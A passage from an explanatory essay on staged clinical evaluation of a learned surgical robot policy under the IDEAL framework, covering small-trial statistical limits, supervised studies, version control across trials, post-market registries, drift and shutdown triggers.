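The IDEAL Collaboration recommends that, before moving on from stage 0, researchers do any study that could prevent predictable harm to the first patient. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* describes stage 1 as involving fewer than ten highly selected patients.

Choosing straightforward patients is right for their safety, but it repeats the selection that makes training data unrepresentative. To limit this, the team should list everyone it considered and give the reason for each exclusion. The IDEAL Collaboration also says that patients should be told, before they consent, how much experience there is with a new device. For a learned policy, this should include how many of the training demonstrations came from people with anatomy and disease similar to theirs.

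A trial of nine patients can reveal obvious problems, such as a camera that fogs or a surgeon who can't comfortably take over from the robot, but it can't establish that serious injuries are rare. Even if none of the nine were injured, the true injury rate could be as high as 28%.

Supervision allows a stronger conclusion from a moderate number of patients, if the team counts wrong approaches as well as injuries. Suppose the policy approaches the wrong structure with probability w, and the surgeon fails to stop it in time with probability m. The injury rate from this cause is then

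h = w × m

If 100 supervised operations pass without a wrong approach, then by the rule of three the rate of wrong approaches is below about 3%. If surgeons also stop all of 30 staged wrong approaches on phantoms, the share they fail to stop is below about 10%. Together, these limits put the rate of unstopped wrong approaches below 0.3%, although the confidence in the combined result is closer to 90% than 95%.

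That is far fewer than 1,000 operations, but the calculation assumes that surgeons catch real errors as reliably as staged ones. Anatomy that misleads the policy may mislead the surgeon too. If surgeons missed half of the real wrong approaches, the limit on h would rise to 1.5%. The result would also apply only to patients like the 100 in the study, and only while a surgeon is watching. It could justify a larger supervised study, perhaps adding harder cases one type at a time, but not letting the policy operate unsupervised.

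The policy has to stay the same throughout the larger study. Vasey and colleagues accept that developers may improve a system during early clinical studies if they do so safely and report the changes. However, 800 clean operations with one version cannot automatically count towards the 1,000 needed for a retrained one. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) argues that increasing autonomy makes one-off evaluation obsolete and continuous evaluation necessary. For a learned policy, this could mean keeping one version fixed through each trial and repeating the bench and silent tests before introducing another.

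A randomised trial comparing a learned policy with surgeons would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bile duct injuries from 0.5% to 1%. Guzman and colleagues propose large trials for systems that can take irreversible actions by themselves, but they give the minimum number of procedures only as "X" in their table.

### Monitoring after the trials

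Some anatomy is so rare that it will appear only once the policy is in ordinary use. IDEAL's stage 4 therefore covers all eligible patients. BMJ Surgery IT (2023) notes that a registry can start with the earliest use in people, and recommends collecting a small amount of data that is cheap and easy to record. For the duct-cutting policy, that could be the software version, the anatomy the surgeon saw, whether the robot signalled for help, whether the surgeon intervened, and any complication in the following weeks. Including every patient would provide the number of operations, which injury reports lack, so researchers could calculate risk by subgroup.

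Performance can also change while the software stays the same. Guzman and colleagues call this drift and attribute it to changes in patients or clinical practice. For example, a hospital might start using the robot in emergencies or buy a new endoscope. Guzman and colleagues propose monthly reports, compulsory registries and triggers that automatically shut down a high-risk system.

A hospital that relied on injuries alone would be slow to act. At a rate of 0.3%, three injuries are expected in 1,000 operations, and seven or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the hospital waited for the seventh, several people would already have been harmed. Wrong approaches and requests for help are more common, so they give an earlier warning, especially if the registry compares them between hospitals and types of anatomy. A single cut through the wrong tube should be enough to suspend that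 version everywhere until the developer has found the cause, because every other robot runs the same policy.

A shared registry of first uses in people could also prevent other teams from repeating a harmful attempt. *IDEAL-D* proposes such a registry, which developers would search before their own first use. It notes that companies might not report failures that could later be used against them in court, and suggests legal protection like that for incident reports in transport and energy.

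Developers may not complete these later stages without pressure from regulators or hospitals. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found published evaluations only up to stage 2b for most surgical robots. Intuitive's robots were the exception, as the company had had more than twenty years to collect long-term results.
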